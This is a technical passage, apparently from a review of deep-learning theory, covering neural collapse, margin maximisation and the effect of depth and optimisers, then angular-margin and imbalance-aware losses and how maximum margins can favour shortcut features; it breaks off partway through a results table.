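The link to margins is clearest in the unconstrained features model, which drops every layer before the last and treats each training example's feature vector as a variable to be optimised directly, like a weight. Suppose there are $K$ classes with $n$ examples each and no biases, so the logit for class $k$ on example $i$ of class $c$ is $w_k \cdot h_{ic}$. Doubling all the weights and features multiplies the logits by four, so the model is homogeneous of degree 2. Lyu and Li's theorem therefore applies, and gradient flow heads towards a KKT point of the problem of maximising the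 smallest margin for a given norm.

How large can the smallest margin $\gamma$ be? For an example of class $c$, the correct logit must exceed each of the $K-1$ others by at least $\gamma$. Adding up these inequalities gives

$$K\,(w_c - \bar w) \cdot h_{ic} \ge (K-1)\gamma$$

where $\bar w$ is the average weight vector. Averaging over the examples of a class replaces $h_{ic}$ with $\mu_c$. Adding the results for all classes and dividing by $K$ gives

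$$\sum_c (w_c - \bar w) \cdot \mu_c \ge (K-1)\gamma$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the left-hand side is at most $\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert w_c - \bar w\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c \lVert\mu_c\rVert^2}$. The first factor is at most $\lVert W\rVert$, the norm of all the weights together, because subtracting the average from a set of vectors never increases their total squared length. The second is at most $\lVert H\rVert/\sqrt n$, where $\lVert H\rVert$ is the norm of all the features together, because averaging the features of a class cancels their differences and so loses length. Therefore

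$$\gamma \le \frac{\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert H\rVert}{(K-1)\sqrt n}$$

Reaching this limit requires every inequality in the derivation to hold with equality. Averaging the features in a class must not reduce their norm, so every feature must equal its class mean (NC1). Spread within a class uses up norm without raising the smallest margin. The weight vectors must also average to zero and be proportional to the class means (NC3).

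Finally, every rival class's logit must be exactly $\gamma$ below the correct class's. This means $\lVert w_c\rVert^2 - w_c \cdot w_k$ equals the same number $a$ for every pair of classes. The weight vectors sum to zero, so adding over the rivals $k$ gives $K\lVert w_c\rVert^2 = (K-1)a$. All the weight vectors then have the same length, and $w_c \cdot w_k = -a/K$, so the cosine between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, which is NC2. With class means of equal length, the class with the highest logit is also the one with the nearest mean, which is NC4. This arrangement fits in any feature space with at least $K-1$ dimensions.

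*The Implicit Bias of Depth* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2026) cites a 2022 proof by Wenlong Ji and colleagues that the simplex is the model's only local optimum, so a network cannot get stuck at a worse one. Every other critical point is a saddle, where some small change improves the margin.

This derivation does not use the inputs, so two almost identical photographs with different labels can have features as far apart as those of a cat and a truck. Shuffling all the labels at random would give clusters just as tight and a margin just as large. The model also does not place a cat's feature closer to a dog's than to a truck's. It has no rule for turning a new input into a feature, so it cannot be used to predict test accuracy.

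The model reasonably approximates a network only if its earlier layers are flexible enough to place the training features almost anywhere. Garrod and colleagues accept it for networks with far more weights than the training data require, but warn that it may fail for smaller ones. It also assumes that the classes are equal in size. When some classes are much rarer than others, the optimum changes and the rare classes can merge, an effect called minority collapse.

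### Depth can favour a different arrangement

In the model so far, a single weight matrix follows the free features. Garrod and colleagues instead use $L$ weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, so the logits of all training examples form the matrix $Z = W_L \cdots W_1 H$. They prove that the simplex is no longer the best arrangement when $L = 2$ and there are at least six classes, or when $L \ge 3$ and there are at least four.

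The reason is that multiplying matrices of fixed norm shrinks the result less when their rank is lower. A matrix stretches vectors by certain factors, its singular values, along a set of perpendicular directions. Its rank is the number of directions with a non-zero factor, and its squared norm is the sum of the squared singular values. Late in gradient flow, all $L+1$ matrices in the product approach the same singular values, up to scale. If each matrix has norm 1, spread equally over $r$ directions, its non-zero singular values are $1/\sqrt r$, and those of the product are $r^{-(L+1)/2}$. A smaller $r$ makes the product's singular values larger, and this advantage grows with every extra layer.

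With ten classes and one example each, the simplex uses nine directions. A class's own logit is proportional to 0.9 and every other logit to −0.1, a difference of 1, so the margin is $9^{-(L+1)/2}$. Arranging the classes in five opposite pairs, each along its own axis, uses only five directions. A class's own logit is then proportional to ½, its partner's to −½, and the other eight are 0. The smallest difference is ½, so the margin is half of $5^{-(L+1)/2}$. Spacing all ten classes evenly around a circle uses two directions.

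| Weight matrices after the features ($L$) | Simplex | Five opposite pairs | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 0.0048 |

With one matrix, the simplex has the largest margin of the three. With two or three matrices the pairs do, and with five the circle does. Garrod and colleagues prove that the circle is optimal as depth goes to infinity, at least among arrangements that satisfy NC1 and two further symmetry conditions.

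The circle is a softmax code, a term Jiachen Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2023 for the arrangements with the largest margin when the feature space has too few dimensions for a simplex. The deep model's feature space has enough dimensions, but depth leads to the same arrangements. Earlier researchers had found that the simplex is not optimal in deep models with a penalty on the norms, and attributed this to the penalty. Garrod and colleagues use no penalty, so depth alone is enough to make the simplex suboptimal.

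The arrangements with fewer directions have larger margins because their logits are larger, even though they separate the classes less well by angle. Every two class means are 96.4° apart in the simplex, but most are only 90° apart in the five pairs. Yet with $L = 3$ and every matrix at norm 1, the closest class means in the last hidden layer are farther apart for the pairs (0.089) than for the simplex (0.052), because the features of the pairs are longer. Rescaling the logit matrix $Z$ to norm 1 reverses the ranking, with margins of 0.33 for the simplex, 0.22 for the pairs and 0.027 for the circle. Garrod and colleagues describe the low-rank solutions as trading discrimination between classes for confidence, and suggest that they may generalise worse.

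Their experiments with real networks are consistent with this. They attached fully connected ReLU layers to a ResNet-20 and trained the network on MNIST and CIFAR-10. With a single layer after the ResNet, the logits spanned about nine directions, as the simplex requires. With more layers, the logits spanned fewer directions, especially on MNIST. Across 45 networks trained on MNIST, those whose logits spanned fewer directions tended to have lower test accuracy, although the relationship was loose.

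The simplex is common even though depth favours other arrangements. It is still a local optimum in the deep model, so a network that gets close enough will stay there. Whether it gets that close depends on the start of training, where Garrod and colleagues find two opposing effects. While the logits are small, larger singular values grow faster than smaller ones, which pushes the network towards fewer directions. With $L = 3$, for example, a singular value four times as large as another grows about twice as fast in proportion to its size. In a wide network with random initial weights, however, the first steps of training enlarge all $K-1$ directions almost equally, so there is little difference between the singular values to amplify. By the time the logits are large, the network is already near the simplex.

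In the ResNet-20 experiments, widening the added layers generally raised the number of directions, as this account predicts. Garrod and colleagues also suspect that skip connections promote collapse, but they have not tested this. Most of the networks in the 2020 experiments had skip connections, and VGG, which has none, showed the weakest collapse.

### Which training choices produce collapse?

Whether features cluster depends a good deal on the optimiser and the form of weight decay. In *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two convolutional networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, in about 3,900 runs that varied the optimiser, learning rate, momentum and weight decay. They compared coupled and decoupled weight decay. Coupled decay, as in Adam, adds a multiple of each weight to its gradient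 before the optimiser rescales the gradient. Decoupled decay, as in AdamW, shrinks the weights in a separate step.

The table gives final NC1 and NC3 values, where lower means closer to collapse. The first two columns come from ResNet9 networks that Zhao and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST in a common setup. The last two come from the run with the lowest NC3 value for each optimiser.

| Optimiser | NC1, common setup | NC3, common setup | NC1, best run | NC3, best run |
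|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, coupled decay | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| SGD, decoupled decay | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Adam (coupled) | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| AdamW (decoupled) | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The last two columns support a narrower claim than Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that AdamW does not produce neural collapse. AdamW can gather features into clusters as tight as any other optimiser's, but its weight vectors do not line up with the class means.

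Their explanation starts from the sum of the last layer's weight vectors. If the vectors form a simplex, this sum must vanish relative to their size. For each example, the gradients of cross-entropy with respect to the logits add up to zero across classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum. Only weight decay changes it, shrinking it exponentially.

AdamW upsets this balance because it rescales each gradient separately. In the extreme case of sign descent, each step uses only the gradients' signs. If ten gradients add up to zero and one is negative while nine are positive, their signs add up to 8. Each step then pushes the sum of the weights away from zero, and decoupled decay can only hold it at a fixed distance. Coupled decay acts before the optimiser takes the sign, so it can flip the sign once the weights are large enough, and with a suitably shrinking step size the sum returns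 to zero. Zhao and colleagues prove this for a last layer trained on fixed features that already form a simplex, which is much simpler than a real network.

In these experiments, none of the optimisers came close to collapse without weight decay. The free-features model does reach the simplex without decay, but only in the limit of very long training, and 200 epochs is far from that limit. Under gradient descent without decay, the sum of the weight vectors stays at its starting value and becomes negligible only relative to the weights, which grow slowly.

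Zhao and colleagues also gradually shifted a fixed total of weight decay from the decoupled to the coupled form. NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy on MNIST hardly changed. MNIST leaves little room for accuracy to vary, but the result at least shows that a network can classify well without complete neural collapse.

*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (Rupa, 2026) studied when collapse begins, mostly in fully connected networks on MNIST. With cross-entropy and Adam, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance stayed above 0.076 for 600 epochs, even though training accuracy had been 100% since epoch 10. Papyan and colleagues saw far stronger collapse on MNIST with cross-entropy in 350 epochs, so the stall is probably specific to Rupa's setup. When Rupa switched to squared error after 200 epochs, the ratio fell below 0.01 at around epoch 300.

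Squared error trains the correct logit towards 1 and the others towards 0, so the margin has a target of 1 and training does not push it higher. In Rupa's baseline network, the average length of the features fell from about 27 to about 1 as the clusters tightened. In Kornblith and colleagues' ImageNet networks, squared error gave much higher class separation than cross-entropy. Clusters therefore don't require a growing raw margin, and a loss that holds the margin at a fixed value can produce tighter ones.

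Rupa varied several other choices, usually with three runs each:

- Weight decay had a useful range. The network reached a ratio of 0.01 after 380 epochs with a decay of $10^{-5}$ and after 290 with $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but with $5 \times 10^{-4}$ it stalled at about 0.03.
- Networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units reached 0.01. Those with the smoother tanh and GELU units reached only the looser threshold of 0.05, and those with SiLU units levelled off just above it.
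- Wider networks collapsed sooner, after 257 epochs at a width of 1,024 and 383 at a width of 128.

Too much weight decay stopped collapse here, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that more decay strengthened collapse until the network failed to train. The two studies used different losses and different measures of NC1, so their thresholds are not comparable.

Many networks never train long enough to collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked NC1 over a standard number of training steps in a ResNet-50 on two image datasets and in BERT, a language model, on two text datasets. NC1 fell in the first few epochs, then stayed roughly constant on all four datasets. Data augmentation also works against collapse by adding variation within each class. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* reports that the spread within a class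 still averaged about 33% of the length of the class mean in its experiments.

### Do the clusters hold for new images?

Everything so far concerns training examples. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) asked whether the features of new images collapse too, and defined two versions of test collapse. In strong test collapse, every new input maps to the feature mean of its most probable class. In weak test collapse, every new input maps to one of $K$ points, but it may be the wrong one.

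If collapse is defined as occurring for a training set of any size, given enough training time, then strong test collapse is practically impossible, because a network trained on ten images would have to classify new ones as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is possible in principle, but the network would have to map a continuous range of inputs to just $K$ points.

Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets to near-zero training loss. They measured the average squared distance of features from their class mean, divided by the average squared distance of the class means from the global mean. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio approached zero on the training images but levelled off well above zero on the test images. To check for weak collapse, they replaced the class means with centres found by clustering the test features. This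 lowered the ratio, but it still did not approach zero. On every dataset, the test features were much more spread out than the training features.

The spread of training features and the spread of test features can move in opposite directions. When Hui and colleagues raised the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000, the features of test images became more concentrated and those of training images became less so. They note that stopping training at a fixed loss weakens this comparison, because with unlimited time they would expect the training features to collapse completely at every training set size.

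Collapse on the training set is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on new data. A network could collapse perfectly on its training examples and still classify new inputs at random. A network that sees each example at most once, as many large models do, may never fit its training set closely enough to collapse, but it can still be as accurate as one that does. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) describes experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which ResNet-18 networks trained with three different optimisers all collapsed on the training set but differed in test performance.

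More recent theory sets out conditions under which clustering does help. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, rescale the features so that the longest has length 1. Let $a$ be the distance from a class's mean feature to its boundary with one rival, and $v$ the variance of the features within the class, measured over all possible inputs and not just the training set. They show that the probability of confusing the class with that rival is at most

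$$\frac{1}{1 + a^2/v}$$

provided the mean is on the correct side of the boundary. Suppose each of nine rivals has a boundary at distance 0.5. A variance of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.038 per rival, or 35% in total, which is almost useless. A variance of 0.0001 brings the total down to 0.4%. The bound depends on the distance relative to the spread, so scaling up all the features, which would enlarge the raw margin, leaves it unchanged.

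Sakamoto and Sato then bound the gap between this variance and the variance on the training set, using a measure of network complexity that depends on the weight matrices. When the gap is small, collapse on the training data implies tighter clusters on new data. They use this to explain grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after a network has fitted its training set. In their analysis, the network fits the data and tightens the clusters on separate time scales, and the strength of weight decay determines how far the tightening lags behind the fitting.

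This is compatible with Hui and colleagues' findings, since the spread on new data can shrink without vanishing. They also warned against reading much into such shrinkage, because almost any network that makes fewer errors must have less scattered features. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves that, for one kind of data, training leads to both approximate NC1 and a test error that tends to zero as the number of training examples grows. The proof assumes that a linear classifier could already separate the classes with a clear gap, which is generally not true of natural photographs.

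## What happens when the loss sets the margin?

Cross-entropy has no setting for the size of the margin, so the margin it produces depends on the length of training, the optimiser and the weight decay. Other losses include a target margin. Some set a large margin for every class, some set larger margins for rare classes than for common ones, and some push every example towards the same margin.

### Margins measured as angles

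Without a bias, each logit is the product of two lengths and a cosine:

$$z_k = \lVert w_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the feature and the weight vector of class $k$. A network can enlarge its margins by lengthening these vectors, which tightens nothing, or by turning each feature towards the weight vector of its own class. Angular-margin losses make the turning necessary. During training they lower the correct class's score, so a feature must be closer to its own weight vector than a correct prediction alone would require.

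Liu, Wen and colleagues (2016), in *Large-Margin Softmax Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks*, multiply the angle between a feature and the correct class's weight vector by a whole number $\alpha$, so that $\cos\theta_y$ becomes $\cos(\alpha\theta_y)$. But a cosine rises again after 180°, so with $\alpha = 2$, a feature at 120° would score higher than one at 90°. Liu and colleagues therefore keep the score decreasing by using $(-1)^k\cos(\alpha\theta_y) - 2k$ when $\theta_y$ is between $k\pi/\alpha$ and $(k+1)\pi/\alpha$.

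Two later losses for face recognition avoid the problem of multiplying the angle. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, subtract a constant $\kappa$ from the cosine. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, add a constant $\beta$ to the angle. Both fix the lengths of features and weight vectors at 1 and multiply all the cosines by a scale $s$. Deng and colleagues combine the three kinds of margin in one formula for the correct class's logit:

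$$z_y = s\,\big(\cos(\alpha\theta_y + \beta) - \kappa\big)$$

The other logits remain $s\cos\theta_k$, and the softmax and cross-entropy follow as usual.

Suppose a feature of class 1 lies between the weight vectors of classes 1 and 2. Without a margin, the feature only has to be closer to the class 1 vector than to the class 2 vector. A margin lowers the class 1 score, and the table gives the largest angle from the class 1 vector at which the lowered score still matches the class 2 score.

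| Loss | Condition for class 1 | Weight vectors 90° apart | Weight vectors 60° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | $\theta_1 < \theta_2$ | 45° | 30° |
| Large-margin softmax, $\alpha = 2$ | $2\theta_1 < \theta_2$ | 30° | 20° |
| CosFace, $\kappa = 0.35$ | $\cos\theta_1 - 0.35 > \cos\theta_2$ | 30.7° | 9.5° |
| ArcFace, $\beta = 0.5$ (28.6°) | $\theta_1 + 28.6° < \theta_2$ | 30.7° | 15.7° |

The three losses are almost interchangeable when the two classes' weight vectors are 90° apart, but they differ when the classes are similar. If the loss multiplies the angle, the gap between the classes shrinks as their weight vectors get closer, from 30° to 20° here, so the classes that are hardest to tell apart get the smallest margin. ArcFace's gap stays at 28.6°.

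The conditions apply only in training, where they shape the features through the gradient. Suppose a feature lies at 30° from its own weight vector and 60° from the other, with $s = 64$. Without a margin, the logit gap is 23.4 and the loss is about $7 \times 10^{-11}$, so the example has almost no influence on the network. ArcFace lowers the correct score to $64\cos 58.6°$, which reduces the gap to 1.3 and raises the loss to 0.24, so the gradient keeps moving the feature towards its own weight vector.

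### Why the losses fix the lengths

If feature lengths were not fixed, a network could change them instead of meeting the angular requirement. Wang and colleagues point out that ordinary cross-entropy gives easy examples much longer features than hard ones, so length compensates for a poor angle. A cosine margin would have a worse effect early in training, when the correct class's lowered score is often below another class's and the network could reduce the loss just by shrinking the feature. Fixing the lengths also makes practical sense because face recognition systems usually compare two photographs by the angle between their features, which discards anything the network encodes in the lengths.

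Fixing the lengths limits the logits to between $-s$ and $s$, and $s$ must be large enough for the loss to become small. Suppose a feature coincides with its own weight vector and the $K$ weight vectors form the simplex arrangement. The correct logit is $s$ and every other is $-s/(K-1)$. For the correct class to reach probability $P$, the scale must be at least

$$s \ge \frac{K-1}{K}\log\frac{(K-1)P}{1-P}$$

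With 10,000 classes and $P = 0.99$, this is 13.8. At $s = 1$, even a perfectly placed feature would give its class a probability of only about 0.0003. Deng and colleagues use $s = 64$.

### What angular margins change in practice

In face verification, a system decides whether two photographs show the same person, usually someone absent from the training set. It discards the network's last layer and compares the angle between the two photographs' features with a threshold. For this to work, features from photographs of one person must be closer together than features from photographs of different people, and falling on the correct side of a classification boundary does not guarantee that.

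Deng and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on half a million photographs of about 10,000 people, changing only the loss. The table gives verification accuracy in per cent on three test sets: LFW (photographs taken in uncontrolled settings), CFP-FP (frontal views compared with profiles) and AgeDB-30 (the same person at different ages). SphereFace, an earlier loss, multiplies the angle, as large-margin softmax does.

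| Loss | LFW | CFP-FP | AgeDB-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 99.08 | 94.39 | 92.33 |
| Fixed lengths, no margin | 98.56 | 89.79 | 88.72 |
| SphereFace (angle × 1.35) | 99.11 | 94.38 | 91.70 |
| CosFace ($\kappa = 0.35$) | 99.51 | 95.44 | 94.56 |
| ArcFace ($\beta = 0.5$) | 99.53 | 95.56 | 95.15 |

Fixing the lengths without adding a margin lowered accuracy, so ArcFace's gain on AgeDB-30 is larger over the normalised baseline (6.4 points) than over ordinary cross-entropy (2.8 points). The comparison with ordinary cross-entropy is the one that matters when choosing a loss.

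ArcFace produced tighter classes than the normalised baseline. On the training photographs, it reduced the average angle between a feature and its class centre from 50.5° to 38.5° and increased the average angle between neighbouring centres from 59.2° to 65.8°. On the new faces in LFW, the within-class angle fell from 34.0° to 28.1°, but the angle between neighbouring centres hardly changed (65.6° to 66.6°). The angle between the weight vectors and the class centres also fell, from 44° to 14°.

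Tight clusters alone did not match ArcFace's accuracy. When Deng and colleagues penalised the within-class angle directly, it fell to 12.9° on LFW, less than half of ArcFace's, but neighbouring class centres were only 26.3° apart. The ratio of the first angle to the second was 0.49, compared with 0.42 for ArcFace. Accuracy on AgeDB-30 was 90.9%, well below ArcFace's.

Differences between the angular losses are small compared with other sources of error. On MegaFace, which requires finding a person among a million distractors, with the same network and training data, ArcFace identified 81.0% of faces and CosFace 80.6%. Correcting wrong labels in the benchmark raised both figures to about 98%.

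The evidence for ordinary classification is older. Liu and colleagues compared large-margin softmax ($\alpha = 4$) with cross-entropy on the same convolutional networks. The error fell from 32.7% to 29.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 9.05% to 7.58% on CIFAR-10. With data augmentation, the CIFAR-10 error fell by only 0.58 points, from 6.50% to 5.92%. They attribute the gains to less overfitting, since a harder target is less easily met by memorising. The smaller gain with augmentation fits that explanation. Training with the large-margin loss was also harder, and with thousands of classes they had to start close to ordinary softmax and phase the margin in.

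A more recent paper, *A margin-based replacement for cross-entropy loss* (Spratling and Schütt, 2025), compares cross-entropy with a loss based on raw margins. Its starting point is that cross-entropy depends on every rival class, so a wrong prediction can have a lower loss than a correct one. If the first of four classes is correct, the logits (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) give the right prediction with a loss of 1.04, while (0.6, 0.7, 0, −3.5) give a wrong prediction with a loss of only 0.98.

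The classical alternative, multi-class margin loss, gives each wrong class $k$ an error of $\max(0,\, z_k - z_y + \mu)$ and averages these errors over the classes. Once every wrong class's logit is at least $\mu$ below the true class's logit $z_y$, the example stops affecting the weights. But if only one of 1,000 classes still violates the margin, averaging divides its error by 1,000, and learning nearly stops before that class meets the margin. Spratling and Schütt's high error margin loss (HEM) averages only the errors that are at least as large as the mean, so the one remaining error keeps its full size.

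They tested more than eighteen architectures on eight datasets. On standard test images, the classical loss was clearly less accurate than cross-entropy, while HEM was only slightly less accurate, a difference they call insignificant. HEM did better than cross-entropy at rejecting images of unknown classes, learning from imbalanced data and learning tasks in sequence. They kept training settings chosen for cross-entropy, so the comparison should not favour HEM, but it did not include CosFace or ArcFace. HEM also sets a minimum for the raw margin, which a network can reach by scaling up its logits. HEM's advantages may come as much from stopping the margin's growth as from enlarging it.

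### Why rare classes can merge

Many real datasets are imbalanced, with thousands of examples of some classes and a handful of others. Cross-entropy weights every example equally, so common classes dominate the average loss. When the imbalance is extreme, the network can no longer tell rare classes apart, a failure that Fang and colleagues named minority collapse in 2021.

They studied a model with freely movable features, like the unconstrained features model, but with limits on the average squared length of the features and weight vectors. As the common classes outnumber the rare ones by a growing factor, the weight vectors of the rare classes converge to the same vector. Two classes with the same weight vector have the same logit on every input, so neither can reach a probability above ½, and each of their examples has a loss of at least $\log 2$, or 0.69. But if the two classes make up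 0.1% of the training set, this can add as little as 0.0007 to the average loss. Separating them would use weight length that could instead enlarge the margins of the other 99.9%.

This argument depends on the caps. Without them, the loss can fall towards zero, but only if every class has a positive margin. Two merged classes have a margin of zero, so a maximum-margin solution never merges them. Minority collapse therefore comes from limited scale, which weight decay imposes in practice.

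### How much larger should a rare class's margin be?

In 2019, Cao and colleagues derived a rule for dividing margin between classes, which they called the label-distribution-aware margin (LDAM). Standard bounds in learning theory limit the test error of class $j$ by a quantity proportional to $1/(\gamma_j\sqrt{n_j})$, where $\gamma_j$ is the smallest margin in the class and $n_j$ its number of examples. With two classes, shifting the boundary gives one class more margin at the other's expense, so $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$ is fixed. The sum of the two bounds is

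$$\frac{1}{\gamma_1\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\gamma_2\sqrt{n_2}}$$

and it is smallest when moving a little margin from one class to the other changes nothing, that is, when $\gamma_1^2\sqrt{n_1} = \gamma_2^2\sqrt{n_2}$. Each margin should therefore be proportional to $n_j^{-1/4}$. With 9,900 examples in one class and 100 in the other, the rare class should get about 3.2 times the margin. The LDAM loss subtracts an offset proportional to $n_y^{-1/4}$ from the correct logit, much as CosFace does, but with a different offset for each class.

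Menon and colleagues (2021) proposed logit adjustment, which adds the logarithm of each class's share of the training set, $\pi_k$, to its logit during training:

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{z_y + \log\pi_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + \log\pi_k}}$$

Training fits the adjusted logits to the class probabilities in the training data, including the imbalance. The added terms account for the imbalance, so the raw logits don't need to reflect it. At test time, the network drops the added terms and predicts the class with the highest raw logit, as if all classes were equally common. This minimises the balanced error, the average of the per-class error rates.

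In the case with 9,900 common and 100 rare examples, the adjustment increases the lead that a rare example's correct logit needs by $\log 99$, or 4.6, and lets a common example's correct logit trail by 4.6 before the loss reaches $\log 2$. LDAM's offsets increase the required lead for every class.

This matters most for inputs that could belong to either class. With logit adjustment, a network with unlimited data and enough flexibility to learn any function would predict the rare class whenever that class had a probability above 1%, the threshold that minimises the balanced error. With LDAM, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero shows that the same network's threshold can never fall below one third, however large the offset for the rare class. LDAM's rule addresses a different problem, which is that a boundary based on very few examples is unreliable.

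Spratling and Schütt cite two comparisons in which logit adjustment outperformed similar losses. In their own experiments, logit adjustment beat HEM on imbalanced data but was worse at rejecting unknown classes.

The margin a class needs also depends on more than its number of examples. In *MARGIN*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) classify vulnerabilities in source code, some of which vary more than others. Writing outside a block of memory can happen in a loop, on the stack or on the heap, while freeing the same memory twice almost always follows the same pattern. Even with equal numbers of examples, the more varied class tends to have more scattered features. Zhang and colleagues therefore adapt the margins to how concentrated each class's features are, and report better results than strong baselines on several public datasets.

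### Which adjustments survive long training?

An offset of 4.6 is large when margins are around 5 and negligible when they are around 1,000. Kini and colleagues (2021) turned this observation into a theorem about linear classifiers on separable data. For two classes, consider a loss with a factor $u_y$ and an offset $v_y$ for each class:

$$\ell = \log\big(1 + e^{-(u_y m - v_y)}\big)$$

Late in training, gradient descent approaches the direction of the shortest weight vector that satisfies $u_y m \ge 1$ on every example. This constraint doesn't include the offset, but it does include the factor $u_y$, which sets the ratio of the two classes' margins.

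Suppose the two classes have equal losses, and the rare class has an offset of 4.6 while the common class has none. When the common class's smallest margin is 5, the rare class's is 9.6, almost twice as large. When the common class's is 100, the rare class's is 104.6, only 5% larger. If the rare class has a factor of ½ instead of an offset, its smallest margin is twice the common class's at any scale.

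Giving rare examples more weight in the loss has the same weakness as an offset, because when the margin is large, multiplying an example's loss by 99 is equivalent to adding $\log 99$ to its offset. Discarding examples from the common class can have a lasting effect because it may remove support vectors, but it also leaves the network with less data to learn from.

A factor below 1 weakens a rare class's influence at the start of training. When the margin is zero and there is no offset, the slope of the loss is $-u_y/2$, so each example from a rare class with a factor of ½ contributes half the usual gradient, and common examples already outnumber these. Kini and colleagues therefore combine factors with offsets, which help early in training.

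Their result assumes that margins grow without limit. Weight decay stops that growth, and so does fixing the lengths of features and weight vectors. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so CosFace's offset of 0.35 remains a fixed fraction of the largest possible difference however long training continues.

### How a maximum margin can favour a shortcut

A classifier with a larger minimum margin is not always better. It may rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In the Waterbirds image dataset, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. The bird alone determines the label, yet networks often rely on the background. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that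 margin maximisation is one reason networks do this.

Their linear example has labels $y = \pm 1$ and inputs

$$x = (Bz,\; y,\; \delta)$$

The first coordinate is a shortcut. It is $z$ scaled up by a factor $B$, where $z$ equals the label $y$ in 90% of the training examples and $-y$ in the rest. The second coordinate is a stable feature that always equals $y$. The remaining coordinates, $\delta$, are random noise with variance 1.

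A weight of 1 on the stable feature gives every example a margin of 1, with a weight vector of length 1. But a much shorter weight vector can reach the same smallest margin. To illustrate, we set $B = 10$, with 300 noise coordinates and 1,000 examples, and make the shortcut wrong on only one example to keep the arithmetic simple. A weight of 0.15 on the shortcut then gives that example a margin of −1.5 and the other 999 a margin of 1.5.

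The next step adds weights along the exception's own noise vector, whose squared length is about 300. Weights with a squared length of $2.5^2/300$, or 0.021, raise the exception's margin by 2.5, to 1. Random noise vectors in 300 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the other margins typically change by only about 0.14, and the smallest margin stays close to 1. The whole weight vector has length 0.21. Its smallest margin per unit of length is nearly five times that of the stable solution, so gradient descent favours this solution over the stable one.

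On a new exception, the memorised noise is useless and the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Puli and colleagues ran the example with about 100 exceptions, again with 300 dimensions and 1,000 training examples, and reversed the shortcut at test time so that it matched the label in only 10% of cases. The linear classifier reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on the test set. It was right on about 90% of test examples where the shortcut matched the label and about 30% of those where it didn't. Penalising the weights helped little. A very small penalty raised test accuracy to about 50% in a version with 800 dimensions, and larger penalties made accuracy worse because the shortcut needs so little weight.

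They also prove that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when exceptions are rare, $B$ is large and there are enough noise coordinates per exception. Accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%. The proof covers cases with more examples than weights, so this reliance on the shortcut does not require excess capacity. But the constant in the condition on noise coordinates is several million, so the experiment with 300 dimensions is far outside the theorem's range and is separate evidence.

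### Giving every example the same margin

Suppose every training example must have the same margin $b$. Any weight on the shortcut raises the margins of examples it matches and lowers those of the exceptions. The noise weights would have to cancel that difference exactly on every example, which random noise makes impossible if there are more examples than coordinates. Puli and colleagues prove that in this case, with probability 1, the only solution is a weight of $b$ on the stable feature and zero on everything else.

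They call losses that push training towards equal margins MARG-CTRL, short for margin control. Each one adapts the ordinary two-class loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = yf$ and $f$ is the network's single output:

- The damped loss replaces $m$ with $m\,(1-\sigma(m/T))$, where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ and $T$ is a setting. This quantity peaks at a margin of about $1.28T$ and then falls, so larger margins raise the loss again.
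- The stitched loss is the ordinary loss up to a chosen margin $u$ and its mirror image beyond it, so margins of $u+1$ and $u-1$ have the same loss.
- The log penalty adds $\lambda\log(1+f^2)$.
- The squared penalty adds $\lambda f^2$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total is lowest at a margin of about 1.18.

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed the squared penalty in 2021 to stop one feature from slowing the learning of others, and called it spectral decoupling. Puli and colleagues show that the linear example violates the assumptions of the theory behind spectral decoupling, although the penalty still works there. All four losses raised test accuracy in the example to 100% or close to it.

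For real data, they fine-tuned pretrained networks on three tasks. In Waterbirds, the groups are the four combinations of bird and background. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut, which also gives four groups. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, with mentions of eight kinds of demographic identity as shortcuts, which gives sixteen groups. They measured accuracy on the worst group because a shortcut lowers accuracy in the groups where it fails.

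Two of the comparison methods, Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, train two networks in sequence. Just Train Twice gives more weight in the second run to examples that the first network misclassified. Correct-n-Contrast uses the first network to infer the groups, then trains the second to give similar features to examples that share a label but come from different groups. Each cell shows the result with settings chosen using group labels on the validation set, followed by the result with settings chosen using only class labels.

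| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.8 / 57.5 | 70.8 / 69.1 | 60.1 / 60.7 |
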